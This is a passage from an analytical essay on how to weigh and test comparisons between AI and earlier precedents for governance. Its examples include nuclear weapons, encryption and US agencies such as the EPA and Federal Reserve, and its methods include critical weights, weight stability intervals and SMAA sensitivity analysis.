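Kroedel and Huber reply that the question is merely vague. If the person is much hotter than you, cooling slightly could make up for gaining one kilogram, but only a huge drop in temperature could make up for gaining a hundred. Cooling by one degree clearly does not make up for gaining a hundred kilograms, but it is less clear whether it makes up for gaining one kilogram. They argue that if weight and temperature were incomparable, both questions should be equally unclear.

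This reply is more convincing for precedents once the comparison has a purpose. Suppose the purpose is to judge whether inspections could work, and the main danger is that inspectors miss some developers. Suppose also, using invented figures, that inspectors find 95% of developers when control is strong and 50% when there is only some control. If 50 organisations can afford the technology and control is strong, inspectors miss 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 on average. If only five can afford it and there is some control, they miss 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. A cost high enough to cut the number of developers from 50 to five would therefore exactly offset the weaker control.

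This exchange rate is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and it would be useless for planning a voluntary moratorium. Some pairs of dimensions may have no common measure even when the purpose is clear. For example, it is hard to say how many missed developers a given level of agreement about the danger would offset.

Morreau allows for exchange rates that people choose. If a sports car is rebuilt with parts from the one James Dean crashed, car enthusiasts and their lawyers may perhaps set their own weights and thresholds for calling it the same car. Morreau objects to settling facts this way, such as whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it. Choosing a model for an AI regulator is more like the car case, so analysts may set exchange rates that suit their purpose if they present them as choices.

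### Vague but not meaningless

Even with a clear purpose, there will usually be several reasonable ways to combine the dimensions. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) consider words such as "healthy" and "athletic". They think it most likely that there are several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions of health, which makes "healthier" vague. The word would be incoherent if there were no acceptable way and precise if there were exactly one. On this view, a comparison is determinately true if it holds on every acceptable way of combining the dimensions, determinately false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise.

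The claim "AI resembles nuclear weapons more than DNA research" is indeterminate in this sense if inspections and a moratorium are both acceptable purposes for the comparison. This is because the invented scores used earlier make nuclear weapons the closer match for inspections and DNA research the closer match for a moratorium. If inspections are the only purpose, nuclear weapons are the closer match whenever findable assets and rivals' ability to check each other together have more weight than trusted scientific bodies. Anyone planning inspections would probably accept that condition, so the claim becomes determinately true, given the scores.

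D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible that words like "similar" are incoherent, because people seem to use them without trouble. Morreau, however, suggests that people often agree about what resembles what because human minds sort things in similar ways. Widespread agreement that AI is like nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that the two really are similar overall.

The result also depends on who decides which ways of combining resemblances are acceptable. Every comparison looks precise if the analyst allows only one set of weights, but if any set is acceptable, the result is determinate only when one precedent dominates another. The analyst should therefore list the acceptable weights and scales, with reasons, before calculating any totals.

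### What an analyst can claim

"AI most resembles nuclear technology" claims too much, because it does not specify a purpose, the dimensions or how to measure them. An analyst with the scores above could defend the more specific claim that, for judging whether inspections could work, the training of leading AI models is closer to nuclear weapons than to 1970s DNA research. That claim would hold on four named dimensions with published scales, for any weights that meet the condition above. Someone who disagrees could then dispute the purpose as well as the numbers.

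When acceptable methods disagree, the analyst should leave the precedents unranked. For example, if there is no defensible way to weigh control against cost, the analyst should report that P is closer to AI on control and Q is closer on cost. Someone drafting an inspection agreement could still study P for ways to track equipment and Q for what happens when more organisations can afford to take part.

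## Finding out whether one dimension's weight decides the answer

People who seem to accept the same scores often argue about a weight. The argument matters only if a weight that one of them would defend changes which precedent ranks first, and a few lines of arithmetic can check this. Sometimes the weight makes no difference, and the two sides disagree about a score instead.

### A row for AI

The RAND table is small enough to check by hand, but Vermeer did not include a row for AI. If we add one, two of the four cells are easy to fill. AI gets a "Yes" for security or safety risks. In one test from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a model that anyone can download turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. AI also gets a "Yes" for dual use, since even AI Frontiers, which denies that AI is a weapon, accepts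 that armed forces are building it into their systems.

The other two cells, high barriers to compete in development and controllable physical assets, are open to dispute. The table shows the share of features on which each precedent matches AI for every combination of answers in those two cells, with all features weighted equally. It counts the internet's "Decreasing over time" as a "No" for barriers.

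| AI has high barriers | AI has controllable assets | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, one precedent matches AI on every dimension and so dominates the rest. Suppose one person fills in both cells with "Yes" and concludes that AI is like nuclear technology, while another fills in both with "No" and concludes that it is like encryption. Swapping weights would not change either person's conclusion, so they need to argue about chips and costs instead.

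If AI has high barriers but nobody can control its assets, the choice between nuclear technology and encryption depends only on the weights. Nuclear technology then differs from AI only on assets, and encryption only on barriers. Each total is 1 minus the weight of the mismatched feature, so nuclear technology leads if barriers have more weight than assets, and encryption leads if they have less. With weights of 0.3 for barriers and 0.2 for assets, nuclear technology leads by 0.80 to 0.70. The weights on risks and dual use affect both totals equally.

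In the last row, every precedent fails to match AI on exactly one feature: barriers for nuclear technology, assets for encryption, dual use for genetic engineering, and risk for the internet. The closest precedent is the one whose mismatch has the smallest weight. The internet would be closest only if risk mattered less than each of the other three features, which few people who want to regulate AI believe. If "Decreasing over time" counts as a "Yes" instead, the internet's score drops to 0.50 and the other three still tie.

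### Barriers and assets at the end of 2026

Good evidence supports both answers on barriers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, and very few organisations can spend such amounts.

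But models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure, and models that run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the leaders within about a year. The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Both lags are short, but someone still had to pay to train the models that others download. Barriers are therefore low for a developer who is content with last year's capabilities, though they remain high for one who wants to lead.

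The evidence on assets is just as mixed. AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear comparison but describes a very concentrated supply chain. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. We would expect such a gap if chip restrictions were holding China back, but a single data centre is weak evidence.

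On the other side, AI Frontiers points to reports of large-scale chip smuggling and expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* implies that inspectors who watched only the leading developers would probably miss most of the world's AI computing power. Trained models are also files that can be copied.

The RAND table also leaves AI's score for controllable assets unclear. Vermeer gives the internet a "Yes" and encryption a "No", yet describes AI's likeness to each in almost the same terms, saying that in both cases the end product is intangible and depends on hardware. AI would get a "Yes" by the standard used for the internet and a "No" by the standard used for encryption.

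For training the most capable models, the answers seem to be "Yes" on barriers and a qualified "Yes" on assets, which makes nuclear technology the closest match. For models about a year behind, both answers are closer to "No", and encryption is the closest match. The mixed cases could still arise if smuggling and new chipmakers put hardware beyond anyone's control while training stays expensive, or if training becomes cheap but still runs on chips that developers rent from a few cloud companies.

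Even a complete match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Vermeer says in a footnote that the features that would make nuclear governance suitable for AI could also describe self-driving vehicles, yet few people want a nuclear-style treaty for those.

### The weight at which the leader changes

With graded scores, the question is how far a weight has to move before a challenger overtakes the leader. The answer is the critical weight. Suppose one dimension has weight *w* and the others share the remaining 1 − *w* equally. Let *G* be the leader's average margin over the challenger on those other dimensions, and *g* the challenger's margin on this one. The leader is ahead by:

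lead = (1 − *w*) × *G* − *w* × *g*

The lead falls to zero when:

*w* = *G* / (*G* + *g*)

The EPA leads the three-agency table when each dimension has a weight of 0.20. It is ahead of the Federal Reserve by 0.92 on intensity, 0.63 on enforcement and 0.88 on uncertainty, and behind by 0.17 on expertise, so *G* is 0.565. The Federal Reserve leads by 0.65 on risk assessment. The critical weight is therefore 0.565 / (0.565 + 0.65), or 0.47. Anderson-Samways and colleagues did not run this weight test or any of those below.

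A challenger can have a critical weight of this kind only on a dimension where it beats the leader. The SEC beats the EPA only on enforcement, and the Federal Reserve beats the EPA on risk assessment and expertise, so there are three critical weights to calculate. The table also gives them for the invented swing weights used earlier, which put 0.40 on enforcement and 0.32 on expertise. With swing weights, the other dimensions' weights keep their proportions as they shrink, and *G* becomes a weighted average.

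| Challenger | Dimension | From equal weights | From the swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Risk assessment | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| SEC | Enforcement | 0.20 to 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.61 |
| Federal Reserve | Expertise | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.32 to 0.69 |

A critical weight therefore also depends on the other weights. Someone who reports a critical weight of 0.47 for risk assessment should say that the other four weights were equal.

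*A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multicriteria Decision-Making Methods* (Triantaphyllou and Sanchez, 1997) gives a different calculation that produces the same results. The analyst divides the gap between two totals by the gap between their scores on one dimension. The result is how much that dimension's weight must change to make the totals equal. For the EPA and the Federal Reserve on risk assessment, that is 0.322 / 0.649, or about 0.50, so the weight would rise from 0.20 to 0.70. The five weights would then add up to 1.50, and dividing each by that sum reduces the risk assessment weight to 0.47.

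This version also shows when no reversal is possible. An analyst would have to lower the weight on intensity by 0.35 to put the Federal Reserve ahead, but that weight is only 0.20.

Hyde's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Analysis Methods For Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, reviews 13 ways of testing such results and credits Triantaphyllou and Sanchez with distinguishing absolute from relative changes in weight. They call a criterion critical if it needs the smallest relative change to alter the answer. With the swing weights, risk assessment needs the smaller absolute rise, 0.20 against 0.21 for enforcement. But enforcement needs the smaller relative rise, because its weight would increase by only about half while the weight on risk assessment would more than double. An analyst who names a single critical dimension should say which measure they used.

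### First place is safer than second

The analyst needs a weight stability interval to check whether the rest of the ranking is stable, because a critical weight for the leader does not show this. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis* (2026) defines the interval as the range of values that one weight can take without changing the ranking. Hyde describes an earlier version by Bertrand Mareschal that can also test only whether the top positions hold, or whether the group of good options stays the same.

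The table gives the intervals for the three agencies, starting again from equal weights.

| Dimension | Weights that keep the EPA first | Weights that keep the Federal Reserve ahead of the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Expertise | 0 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 1 |
| Enforcement | 0 to 0.69 | 0 to 0.22 |
| Risk assessment | 0 to 0.47 | 0.17 to 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.28 |

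The EPA stays first across wide ranges of weights, but the Federal Reserve loses second place to the SEC if the weight on enforcement rises from 0.20 to 0.23. This matters little to someone who wants to study only one agency. A reader with time for two would do better to study all three, or to choose between the Federal Reserve and the SEC for reasons other than their totals.

These intervals assume that one weight changes and the rest adjust in proportion. People rarely disagree about weights in that way. Someone who wants more emphasis on risk assessment usually thinks a particular other dimension deserves less. Mareschal and Wolters (1995) therefore proposed finding the smallest total change to the weights that would put a chosen option first.

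The smallest shift in weight that brings the Federal Reserve level with the EPA moves all of intensity's weight, and a little of uncertainty's, to risk assessment. This shift is 0.21 of the total weight and raises risk assessment's weight to 0.41. If the weight comes equally from the other four dimensions, the Federal Reserve needs a shift of 0.27. The SEC needs a shift of at least 0.35, or 0.49 if the weight comes equally from the other four.

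### Dropping one dimension, then two

A simpler check is to leave out each dimension in turn and average the rest. It suits tables with some suspect columns, because readers can see how the averages change if they reject a column altogether. The last row of the table below leaves out two dimensions at once.

| Dimension left out | EPA | Federal Reserve | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | 0.373 | 0.348 |
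| Intensity | 0.619 | 0.446 | 0.404 |
| Expertise | 0.783 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Enforcement | 0.673 | 0.428 | 0.185 |
| Risk assessment | 0.781 | 0.216 | 0.388 |
| Uncertainty | 0.619 | 0.437 | 0.347 |
| Intensity and uncertainty | 0.492 | 0.555 | 0.422 |

The EPA stays first when any single dimension is removed, and its lead never falls below 0.17. But when intensity and uncertainty are both removed, the Federal Reserve comes first, by 0.56 to 0.49. The EPA has the highest score of any agency on both dimensions, so when only one is removed, the other keeps it first. An analyst who tested only single removals would probably miss this and call the result robust.

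Changing one weight at a time would not have revealed this. With three dimensions left, risk assessment and expertise each have a weight of 0.33, which is well short of the critical weight of 0.47 for risk assessment and less than half the critical weight for expertise. The Federal Reserve wins because both weights rise together while the EPA's two best dimensions are dropped. Hyde warns that single-parameter tests in general miss what happens when several inputs change at once.

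Of the ten ways to remove two of the five dimensions, only this one moves the EPA out of first place. Two others come close. The EPA leads the Federal Reserve by 0.56 to 0.54 without intensity and enforcement, and by 0.56 to 0.53 without enforcement and uncertainty.

The one reversal in ten matters more than its frequency implies, because it falls on the pair of dimensions that is easiest to reject. Somebody could reasonably reject intensity because a regulator can restrict too much, and uncertainty because the counts are tiny and the specialists agreed poorly on the search terms. Few people would design an AI regulator without caring about expertise or enforcement.

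If the comparison covers all 21 agencies in the study's main table and averages whatever scores each one has, removing intensity and uncertainty drops the EPA to fourth. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the National Science Foundation also pass it, both with about 0.50. Each has only two scores left, so their rise reflects the rule for missing data more than anything about banking or science.

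Testing every pair is tedious in a longer table, since ten dimensions make 45 pairs. A better start is to test together the dimensions that share a weakness, because a critic who rejects one will often reject the others. Intensity, risk assessment and uncertainty are all word counts, so an agency with many rules has an advantage on all three. Without them, only expertise and enforcement remain, and the EPA leads the SEC by 0.56 to 0.54. The EPA still ranks first, but most of its large lead came from the length of its rulebook.

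### Agencies that depend on one score

The same test can show which dimension a single agency's total depends on. The National Science Foundation ranks fifth in the main table, at the 99th percentile overall, because it scores 1 on expertise. It uses the risk-assessment terms once and never uses the uncertainty terms, and its intensity score is 0.01. There are no data on enforcement.

The average of its four available scores is 0.25. Without expertise, the average falls to 0.005.

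| Agency | Score left out | Mean with it | Mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Intensity | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Federal Reserve | Risk assessment | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| SEC | Enforcement | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| National Science Foundation | Expertise | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Coast Guard | Intensity | 0.11 | 0.006 |

More weight on expertise would make the problem worse. If the other dimensions share the remaining weight equally and the calculation ignores the missing enforcement score, the Foundation overtakes the EPA when the weight on expertise reaches 0.49. The Federal Reserve overtakes the EPA only at 0.72. A designer who cared a lot about expert staff and trusted the totals would therefore model an AI regulator on a body that funds research.

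Anderson-Samways and colleagues noticed the Foundation's odd position and left the Foundation out of their discussion because it does not regulate. They say that leaving out non-regulators happened to remove most of the agencies with one extreme score. They did not exclude such agencies directly because they thought any definition of an outlier would be complex and arbitrary.

The rule did not catch the Coast Guard, which does regulate. It ranks at the 96th percentile overall, and the researchers suggest it as a subject for a new case study. Yet nearly all of its total comes from the two million binding words in its rules, on matters such as lifesaving equipment. An analyst could have flagged both agencies without an elaborate definition by leaving out one score at a time and marking each case whose average fell nearly to zero.

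A flag is no reason to discard a precedent. The National Science Foundation may be a very good place to learn how a government agency recruits people with doctorates. But readers of an overall ranking need to know that its place depends on that one score.

### Which weights people can defend

A critical weight is useful only when compared with the weights people would defend. *Evaluating the optimal digital transformation strategy using hierarchical sensitivity decision model* (Chen, Lin and Peng, 2026), a study of tourism businesses, reports that the best strategy changes from transforming the business model to improving products and services when the weight on consumers' demand for digital services exceeds 78.68%. A manager who would set that weight between 30% and 50% can ignore the threshold, but it could change the decision of a manager who thinks almost nothing else matters.

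A critical weight is easier to judge when translated back into swings. At the Federal Reserve's critical weight of 0.47, going from no risk-assessment terms to 1,165 is worth almost as much as improving all four other dimensions from worst to best. Someone comparing precedents for an AI regulator that would mainly order companies to assess risks might accept that. But many of the counted terms are banking vocabulary, so that person could accept 0.47 for risk assessment itself and still reject it for this measure. At the SEC's critical weight of 0.69, punishing large companies would have to be worth over twice as much as the other four improvements combined.

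The order of the Federal Reserve and the SEC depends on whether enforcement gets a weight of 0.20 or 0.23, and nobody can defend 0.20 while ruling out 0.23. The order is therefore undecided, and an analyst who reports the equal-weight order as a finding is reporting an arbitrary result.

The analyst can describe the swings, ask each decision-maker for the lowest and highest weight they would accept on each dimension, and keep the widest range that anyone gives reasons for. Decision-makers should state their ranges before they see any critical weights, or they may choose ranges that exclude an unwelcome answer.

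The group then has to test the ranges together. Suppose it accepts any weight from 0.10 to 0.30 on each of the five dimensions. The least favorable weights for the EPA against the Federal Reserve are 0.30 each on expertise and risk assessment, 0.20 on enforcement and 0.10 on each of the other two, and the EPA still leads by 0.06. Because totals change linearly with the weights, the EPA must also lead the Federal Reserve under every other combination in these ranges. The SEC's total stays far below the EPA's.

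If the upper limit rises to 0.35, the EPA no longer leads under every allowed set of weights. With 0.35 on expertise, 0.35 on risk assessment and 0.10 on each of the others, the Federal Reserve leads by 0.56 to 0.52. Both raised weights are far below their critical weights, so a report that listed only critical weights would have missed this reversal. One example doesn't show how common such combinations are, but testing many randomly drawn sets of weights would.

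The RAND table requires a different kind of judgement when AI has high barriers and no controllable assets. With equal weights, the formula gives *G* = 1/3 and, for encryption's advantage on assets, *g* = 1. The critical weight is therefore 0.25, the same as the starting weight. Even a small preference for one feature over the other decides the answer, and a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty about the weights will usually allow either answer.

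The purpose of the comparison can break the tie. For inspections, assets deserve more weight than barriers, so encryption is the closer match, and its lesson is that inspections are likely to fail. Someone planning to license the few companies that can afford to train leading models has reason to give barriers more weight, which makes nuclear technology the closer match.

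## Testing weights, scores and methods together

If each dimension's weight can range from 0.10 to 0.35, only about one in 7,000 of the allowed weight sets puts the Federal Reserve ahead of the EPA. Anderson-Samways and colleagues did not make this calculation or any of the others below that use their data.

### Drawing many sets of weights

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced a decision method that does not require anyone to state weights. The name stands for stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, although later work says "multicriteria". The analyst draws a set of weights at random, ranks the precedents, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each precedent comes first. A later version, *SMAA-2*, counts how often each precedent takes each rank.

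The draws should make every possible set of weights equally likely. *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) gives a simple way to do this. For five dimensions, draw four random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them, and use the gaps between neighboring numbers, including 0 and 1, as the weights. For example, 0.15, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90 give weights of 0.15, 0.25, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.10. Drawing five such numbers and dividing each by their sum produces too many sets of nearly equal weights.

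According to Tervonen, 9,604 draws are enough to put a share within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence, however many dimensions there are. The table gives the exact results that random draws would approximate for the three leading agencies. The last five columns show the average of the weight sets that put each agency first. Tervonen calls this average the central weight vector.

| Agency | Share of weight sets in which it comes first | Intensity | Expertise | Enforcement | Risk assessment | Uncertainty |
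|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 86.8% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Federal Reserve | 11.9% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| SEC | 1.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, describe central weights as an inverse approach, because the analysis starts from a result and finds the weights that would justify it. Someone who wants to model an AI regulator on the SEC can look at the last row and ask whether they would give enforcement about 70% of the weight. Estimating central weights takes more draws when a precedent rarely wins. Tervonen's formula gives about 740,000 draws for the SEC.

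### An exact formula for two precedents

Comparing only two precedents requires no random draws. Let *d*ᵢ be the first precedent's score minus the second's on dimension *i*. If the weights are evenly drawn, the first precedent leads in this share of weight sets:

share = sum, over every *i* with *d*ᵢ > 0, of the product, over every *j* ≠ *i*, of *d*ᵢ / (*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)

This follows from a result about the volume of a sliced simplex, the shape formed by all weights that add up to 1. *Volume of slices and sections of the simplex in closed form* (Lasserre, 2014) gives a short proof. The differences must be distinct and nonzero. The paper also covers the case where some are equal, but an analyst can usually change one of them slightly instead.

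The SEC beats the EPA only on enforcement, by 0.218, so its share is a single product:

0.218/(0.218 + 0.879) × 0.218/(0.218 + 0.262) × 0.218/(0.218 + 0.165) × 0.218/(0.218 + 0.649) = 0.013

If enforcement starts with all the weight, the first factor, 0.20, is the share that can move to intensity before the SEC loses its lead. The other factors are the corresponding limits for expertise, risk assessment and uncertainty.

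The EPA therefore beats the SEC in 99% of weight sets and, by the same formula, beats the Federal Reserve in 88%. The Federal Reserve beats the SEC in only 55%, so neither of those two clearly ranks higher. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) calls such shares "pairwise winning indices" and estimates them from 100,000 draws. They are useful alongside first-place shares because adding a third precedent does not change them if the scales are fixed.

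### Why the share is not a probability of being right

The EPA's 87% is a share of possible weights. It is not the probability that the EPA is the best precedent for an AI regulator, because people don't choose weights at random. In 31% of weight sets drawn uniformly at random, one of the five dimensions has more than half the total weight, which few designers would accept.

Drawing weights evenly is also a choice, and a different distribution gives different shares. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats the distribution of weights as information about preferences. As with equal weights, the result depends on how the analyst divides the table into columns. If the analyst split uncertainty into two columns with identical scores, uncertainty would get a third of the weight on average instead of a fifth, and the Federal Reserve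 would beat the EPA in 5% of weight sets instead of 12%.

Tervonen adds that the shares depend on how the analyst scales the scores, so the ends of each scale need a justification here too.

### Agreeing on an order

When a group agrees only on the order of the weights, the analyst can sort each random set of weights into that order before ranking the precedents. For two precedents, the exact formula still works if the analyst replaces the differences with running averages: the difference on the most important dimension, the average of the first two, the average of the first three, and so on.

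The first order in the table below is the one behind the invented swing weights used earlier. The second swaps enforcement and risk assessment.

| Agreed order of weights, from highest to lowest | EPA first | Federal Reserve first | SEC first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Enforcement, expertise, risk assessment, intensity, uncertainty | 88.1% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Risk assessment, expertise, enforcement, intensity, uncertainty | 21.5% | 78.5% | 0% |

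With the first order, the EPA's share hardly changes, but the SEC replaces the Federal Reserve as its main challenger. With the second, the Federal Reserve comes first in most weight sets. Someone who thinks risk assessment matters most therefore has little reason to rely on the EPA's 87%. A group that reports only the top row could hide a disagreement between its members, so it should first try to agree on an order and, if it can't, show the results for each one.

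Agreed ranges narrow the weights in a similar way. Tervonen's procedure discards any draw in which a weight exceeds its upper limit. An analyst would use it to estimate the Federal Reserve's figure of one in 7,000, although 10,000 accepted draws would contain only one or two such cases.

### The advocate's test

An advocate of one precedent would choose whatever weights suit it best. The analyst can do the same for every precedent in turn, using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. For precedent *a*, the computer looks for the weights that make *m* as large as possible, subject to:

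- *a*'s total is at least *m* higher than each rival's total;
- no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.

If the largest possible *m* is negative, no weighting can put *a* first. Randomly sampling weights cannot prove that none can, because the sample may miss a small set of weights that do.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fourth in the agency study, fails the test on the four dimensions for which it has data. No single agency dominates it. The Federal Reserve has more risk-assessment terms but a weaker enforcement record, and the EPA has the opposite combination. But the average of those two agencies is better than the Comptroller on all four dimensions:

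| Dimension | Comptroller | Average of the EPA and the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Binding words | 153,750 | 2,611,710 |
| Enforcement, out of 100 | 33.5 | 39.8 |
| Risk-assessment terms | 714 | 787 |
| Uncertainty terms | 7 | 52.5 |

Under any weights, the two agencies' average total is higher than the Comptroller's, so at least one of them must score higher than it does. Even with the weights that favour it most, about 0.50 on risk assessment, 0.48 on enforcement and 0.03 on intensity, the Comptroller trails the EPA, the Federal Reserve and the SEC by 0.08. Expertise would not change this unless more than 16% of its staff held doctorates. Anyone proposing the Comptroller as the model for an AI regulator would therefore have to dispute the scores, the scaling or the choice of dimensions.

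Passing the test means much less, because any precedent that leads on one dimension passes if an advocate gives that dimension all the weight. The EPA or the Federal Reserve dominates six of the ten agencies with complete data in the study's main table. The other four, which are the EPA, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Department of Health and Human Services, can all come first. The Department has the highest share of doctorates among the ten, but it comes first in only about six of every 10,000 weight sets.

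The test is more demanding when the advocate must stay within agreed ranges. With weights from 0.10 to 0.35, the SEC's score is always at least 0.16 below the EPA's.

Data envelopment analysis, a technique from economics, also judges each case by the weights that suit it best. Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) say it makes indices of country performance less dependent on subjective weights and on the initial scaling, but warn that other subjective decisions remain.

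### Drawing the scores as well

The calculations so far treat every score as exact. If a panel has scored the precedents, the analyst can draw scores from the raters' answers the same way weights are drawn.

Suppose ten raters score how far governments can control the physical assets needed to train leading AI models, using the scale from 0 to 4. One gives AI a 4, five give it a 3, three give it a 2 and one gives it a 1, for an average of 2.6. Using that average, with the invented weights for inspections and the other scores unchanged, nuclear weapons are closer to AI than DNA research is, by 0.55 to 0.44. But when each rater's score is used separately, nuclear weapons are closer only for the six raters who gave AI a 3 or a 4, and DNA research is closer for the other four.

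In each run, the analyst needs to use the same AI score for every precedent, because drawing a new one for each row would compare nuclear weapons with one version of AI and DNA research with another. It is also often better to draw one rater and use all of that rater's scores, since a rater who is generous to one precedent is probably generous to others.

A study by Tervonen and colleagues shows how to handle correlated scores. They compared ten lift designs for an office building with 19 occupied floors on cost, floor space and four measures of performance, including waiting time and journey time. They simulated 21 versions of a day's traffic, with passenger numbers between 80% and 120% of the forecast. The performance scores were very closely correlated, so they sampled them jointly, because sampling them separately would have biased the results. They also required cost and floor space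 to have weights of at least 0.1 each, so that performance would not count too heavily. After 100,000 draws, they could eliminate half the designs, and four of the remaining five looked like good choices.

Designs were eliminated based on their confidence factor, which is the share of score draws in which an option comes first under its own central weights. A precedent with a low confidence factor may lose even under the weights that best represent its supporters, so anyone who still favours it should look for better evidence about its scores.

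Scores that give only an order, such as "none", "some" and "strong", can also be drawn at random. In the earlier example, precedent P matched AI on control of assets but cost ten times as much, while precedent Q matched AI on cost but had only "some" control instead of "strong". With equal weights, Q is closer to AI if "some" lies more than 70% of the way from "none" to "strong". If "some" is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, P is closer in 70% of draws. If the weights vary as well, P is closer in only 56%. An analyst who varied only the scores would therefore have been too confident in P.

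The value of this extra work depends on how close the comparison is. In *Including Uncertainties in Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, Galarza-Molina and Torres examined three decisions, including how to collect stormwater on a university campus. They concluded that uncertain inputs could change the answer to the harder problems but made no difference to the easier ones.

Sampling from the raters' scores cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share, so close agreement among them can make the result look more reliable than it is.

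### Changing the method

The analyst should also repeat the tests with other reasonable methods. The table shows this for the EPA and the Federal Reserve. In the last row, a weighted geometric mean replaces the weighted sum. It raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a very low score on one dimension lowers the overall score more than it would in a weighted sum.

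| Method | Weight sets in which the EPA beats the Federal Reserve | Critical weight on risk assessment | First place without intensity and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of min-max scores | 88% | 0.47 | Federal Reserve |
| The same, with logarithms of the risk-assessment and uncertainty counts | 97% | 0.76 | EPA |
| Weighted sum of percentiles | about 96% | about 0.83 | EPA |
| Weighted geometric mean of min-max scores | 94% | 0.58 | EPA |

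Percentiles make the EPA's first place look more secure because they reduce the Federal Reserve's lead of 756 risk-assessment terms to one percentile point. Removing intensity and uncertainty no longer drops the EPA from first place, and it leads by 97.7 to 95.0.

But percentiles also create weaknesses that min-max scores do not have. The Federal Reserve's critical weight on expertise falls from 0.72 to about 0.64. Removing intensity and enforcement puts the Federal Reserve narrowly ahead, 98.7 to 98.3, whereas the EPA stayed ahead on min-max scores. An analyst who switched to percentiles and repeated only the test that had failed would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

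Some published tests vary too little to find such problems. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, cites a warning from the statistician Andrea Saltelli that untested indices can be "constructed to tell any story". It tests its weights by changing the two largest, both 20%, by five percentage points, and the rankings hardly move, with correlations above 0.99. It also tries a geometric mean, which moves jurisdictions by 1.13 places on average and leaves the top two and bottom two unchanged. The weight test is less informative than the second test because people who disagree about priorities will often disagree by more than five points. A correlation across the whole ranking can also stay high when the top two change places, and that change is what matters to someone choosing one precedent.

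### Which choices cause the instability

When an analyst varies several choices together, uncertainty analysis measures how much the result varies, and sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each choice. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques*, proposed using both when building indices.

The example below varies three choices. The weights are either equal across all measures or divided equally among expertise, enforcement and risk assessment. The scaling is min-max, with or without first taking logarithms of the two counts. The Federal Reserve's risk assessment score either includes or leaves out its main rule on bank capital, which contains 542 of the 1,165 terms counted for the agency. The top of that scale stays at 1,165 even when the rule is left out. Each cell gives the EPA's lead over the Federal Reserve.

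| Weights | Scaling | Capital rule included | Capital rule left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Min-max | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Equal | With logarithms | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Without intensity and uncertainty | Min-max | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Without intensity and uncertainty | With logarithms | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The average lead is 0.36 with equal weights and 0.07 without intensity and uncertainty. The variance of those two averages is 0.0211, and the variance of all eight results is 0.0247. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.86, the first-order index for weights:

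first-order index = variance of the average result for each option / total variance

A second figure, the total index, also counts a choice's interactions, which are effects that depend on the other choices. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst fixed everything except that choice.

The analyst can calculate both indices for the size of the lead or for the verdict, scored 1 if the EPA comes first and 0 otherwise.

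| Choice | Lead, first-order | Lead, total | Verdict, first-order | Verdict, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Scores | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Scaling | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The weights explain most of the variation in the size of the lead, but all three choices matter equally for which precedent ranks first. The Federal Reserve ranks first in only one of the eight cases, and changing any one of the three choices in that case puts the EPA first. An analyst who looked only at the size of the lead might spend all their time on the weights, when checking whether the capital rule belongs in the count could settle the ranking just as well.

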